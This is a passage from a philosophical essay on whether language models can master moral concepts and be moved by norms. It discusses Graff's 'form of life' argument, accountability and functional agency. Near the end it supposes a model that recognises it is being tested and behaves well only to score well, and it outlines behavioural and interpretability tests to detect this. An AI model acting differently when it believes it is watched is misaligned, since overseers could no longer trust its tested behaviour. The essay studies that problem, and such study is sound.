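The stronger claim, that mastering moral concepts takes a moral upbringing and a moral purpose, is harder to defend. Either the models have mastered the concepts to a considerable extent without any such purpose, or they have somehow acquired the purpose. A defender of the claim can reply that the models haven't really mastered the concepts, citing the 99 percentage points and the cases with buried features. Those failures are real, but three of the six models found the buried features about as well as people did, and people who undoubtedly had a moral upbringing make plenty of mistakes too.

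A better test would be to run the nonsense-word experiment about Ingrid's village on a model, since it could not have learned the word from existing text. If the model got the whisky and the roofer right without any explanation, it would have extended the word to new cases. McDowell could still reply that it was drawing on everything people have written about favours and debts, much as Ingrid can draw on how she would feel about an invoice from a friend. To rule that out, someone would have to train a model on text in which nobody evaluates anything, and there probably isn't enough of it.

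### What else competence might require

Some philosophers think no amount of text would be enough for moral competence. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, argues that moral competence depends on sensitivity, the practical skill of recognising what matters in a situation, which nobody can write down as a set of rules. He thinks people can learn this skill from examples because they share a "form of life". He concludes that artificial agents are unlikely to become fully competent, although they may be feasible in restricted areas of public morality where sensitivity matters less.

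The argument has some force because any set of examples leaves open how to go on. Ten rude acts fit countless rules for classifying an eleventh, and people mostly agree about the eleventh because they mind similar things. A model that doesn't mind them might agree with people for a long time and then diverge in a case where no person would. The results of the experiments on wording look a little like this. One reply to Graff is that a model has vastly more than ten examples, and that they record the reactions of people who do share a form of life. How far a record of people's reactions can substitute for having them is partly an empirical question, and models have already done better than many people expected.

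Groff and Symons (2023) similarly believe that full virtue as Aristotle described it does not lend itself to a straightforward algorithmic treatment. They may be right, but Aristotle listed knowledge separately from choosing an act for its own sake and from having a firm character, so a model could fall short of virtue and still know which acts are just.

Another objection is that participants in a social practice answer to one another, and a model doesn't answer to the people who rate it. The villagers shelling peas hold one another to a standard, and anyone they correct can protest, apologise or correct somebody else the next day. When a rater marks a model's answer down, an algorithm changes some parameters, and the rater usually hears no more about it. Snoswell and colleagues assume something similar when they explain what they mean by saying that a model ought to do something, since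 they place the guilt or blame for any failure on the user or the developer.

This describes training fairly well, but it is less clearly true of a model in use. Models can object to a request, withdraw a claim when corrected, and criticise another model's work, as people do when they hold one another to account. But nothing seems to be at stake for the model, whereas the villager who shells peas badly may lose his neighbours' respect and would mind losing it. If being held to account requires having something to lose, models do not take part in it at present.

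None of this shows that a machine could never be competent with norms. If competence consists in recognising reasons, acting on them and answering for the result, it is hard to see why only biological creatures could have it. People already hold companies to their promises, although a company as such feels nothing. Someone who objects that companies are full of people who do feel must still explain what those feelings contribute that nothing else could. The earlier cases suggest that this is hard to do, since Victor noticed the late laugh without being sorry about it.

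Some writers think the question of full competence can wait. Misselhorn holds in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts* that artificial systems can be moral agents in a functional sense without having the full moral agency that people have. Snoswell and colleagues make no claim about the moral status of models. They want to test models because people already ask them for moral advice and let them act on their behalf. On this view, a patient who asks a chatbot about her dying father needs it to identify what matters and respond well, whether or not it cares.

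That is reasonable up to a point, but even people interested only in functional competence have to ask what a model's good behaviour depends on, because those who deploy it need it to behave well in situations they haven't tested and when nobody is checking. Ann, Beth and Clara behaved identically until the host went to park the car, so someone who had hired one of them to look after the flat would have had a practical reason to find out which one she was.

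### What could show that a model is moved by a norm

A model's statements are poor evidence that it is moved by a norm, in feeling or in action. People who care often say so, and a model trained on their words will produce similar sentences whether or not it cares. Raters may also have rewarded it for sounding concerned. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe how readily people perceive a mind behind fluent language, much as they see faces in clouds. They point out that even the verb "says" encourages us to imagine a speaker who means something.

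Conduct is better evidence, provided that the different motives would lead to different conduct. Researchers could give a model a task in which it scores higher by humiliating someone, and see whether it does so when its instructions permit it and nothing suggests that anyone will look. They could hide the humiliation in the details, so that the model has to notice it unprompted. They could also reword the task to see whether the behaviour stays the same, and remove the humiliation to see whether it changes. A model that passed in many unfamiliar settings would at least not be like Ann. To show that it wasn't like Beth either, the researchers would have to be sure that it hadn't recognised the test, since a model that had could behave well to get a good result.

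Examining a model's internal activity might help show whether it responds to suffering or to approval. Suppose researchers found one pattern of activity that tracked whether the person would suffer, and another that tracked whether someone would approve of the answer. They could suppress each in turn. If the model stopped sparing people only when the first was suppressed, its behaviour would depend on the suffering rather than the approval. The removal experiments of Liga and colleagues could be a starting point, but they concerned verdicts on short phrases, and nobody has yet run this test on a model working on a long task.

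Results like these could show that what a norm protects guides a model's conduct for its own sake, and not only as a means to approval. They wouldn't show that the model feels anything, because people don't agree on which processes in a machine, if any, would be feelings. Someone could accept the results as proof that the model is moved by the norm if they think being moved is only a matter of how one acts and what one's actions depend on, but not if they think, as Ryle did, that it also takes a pang of guilt.
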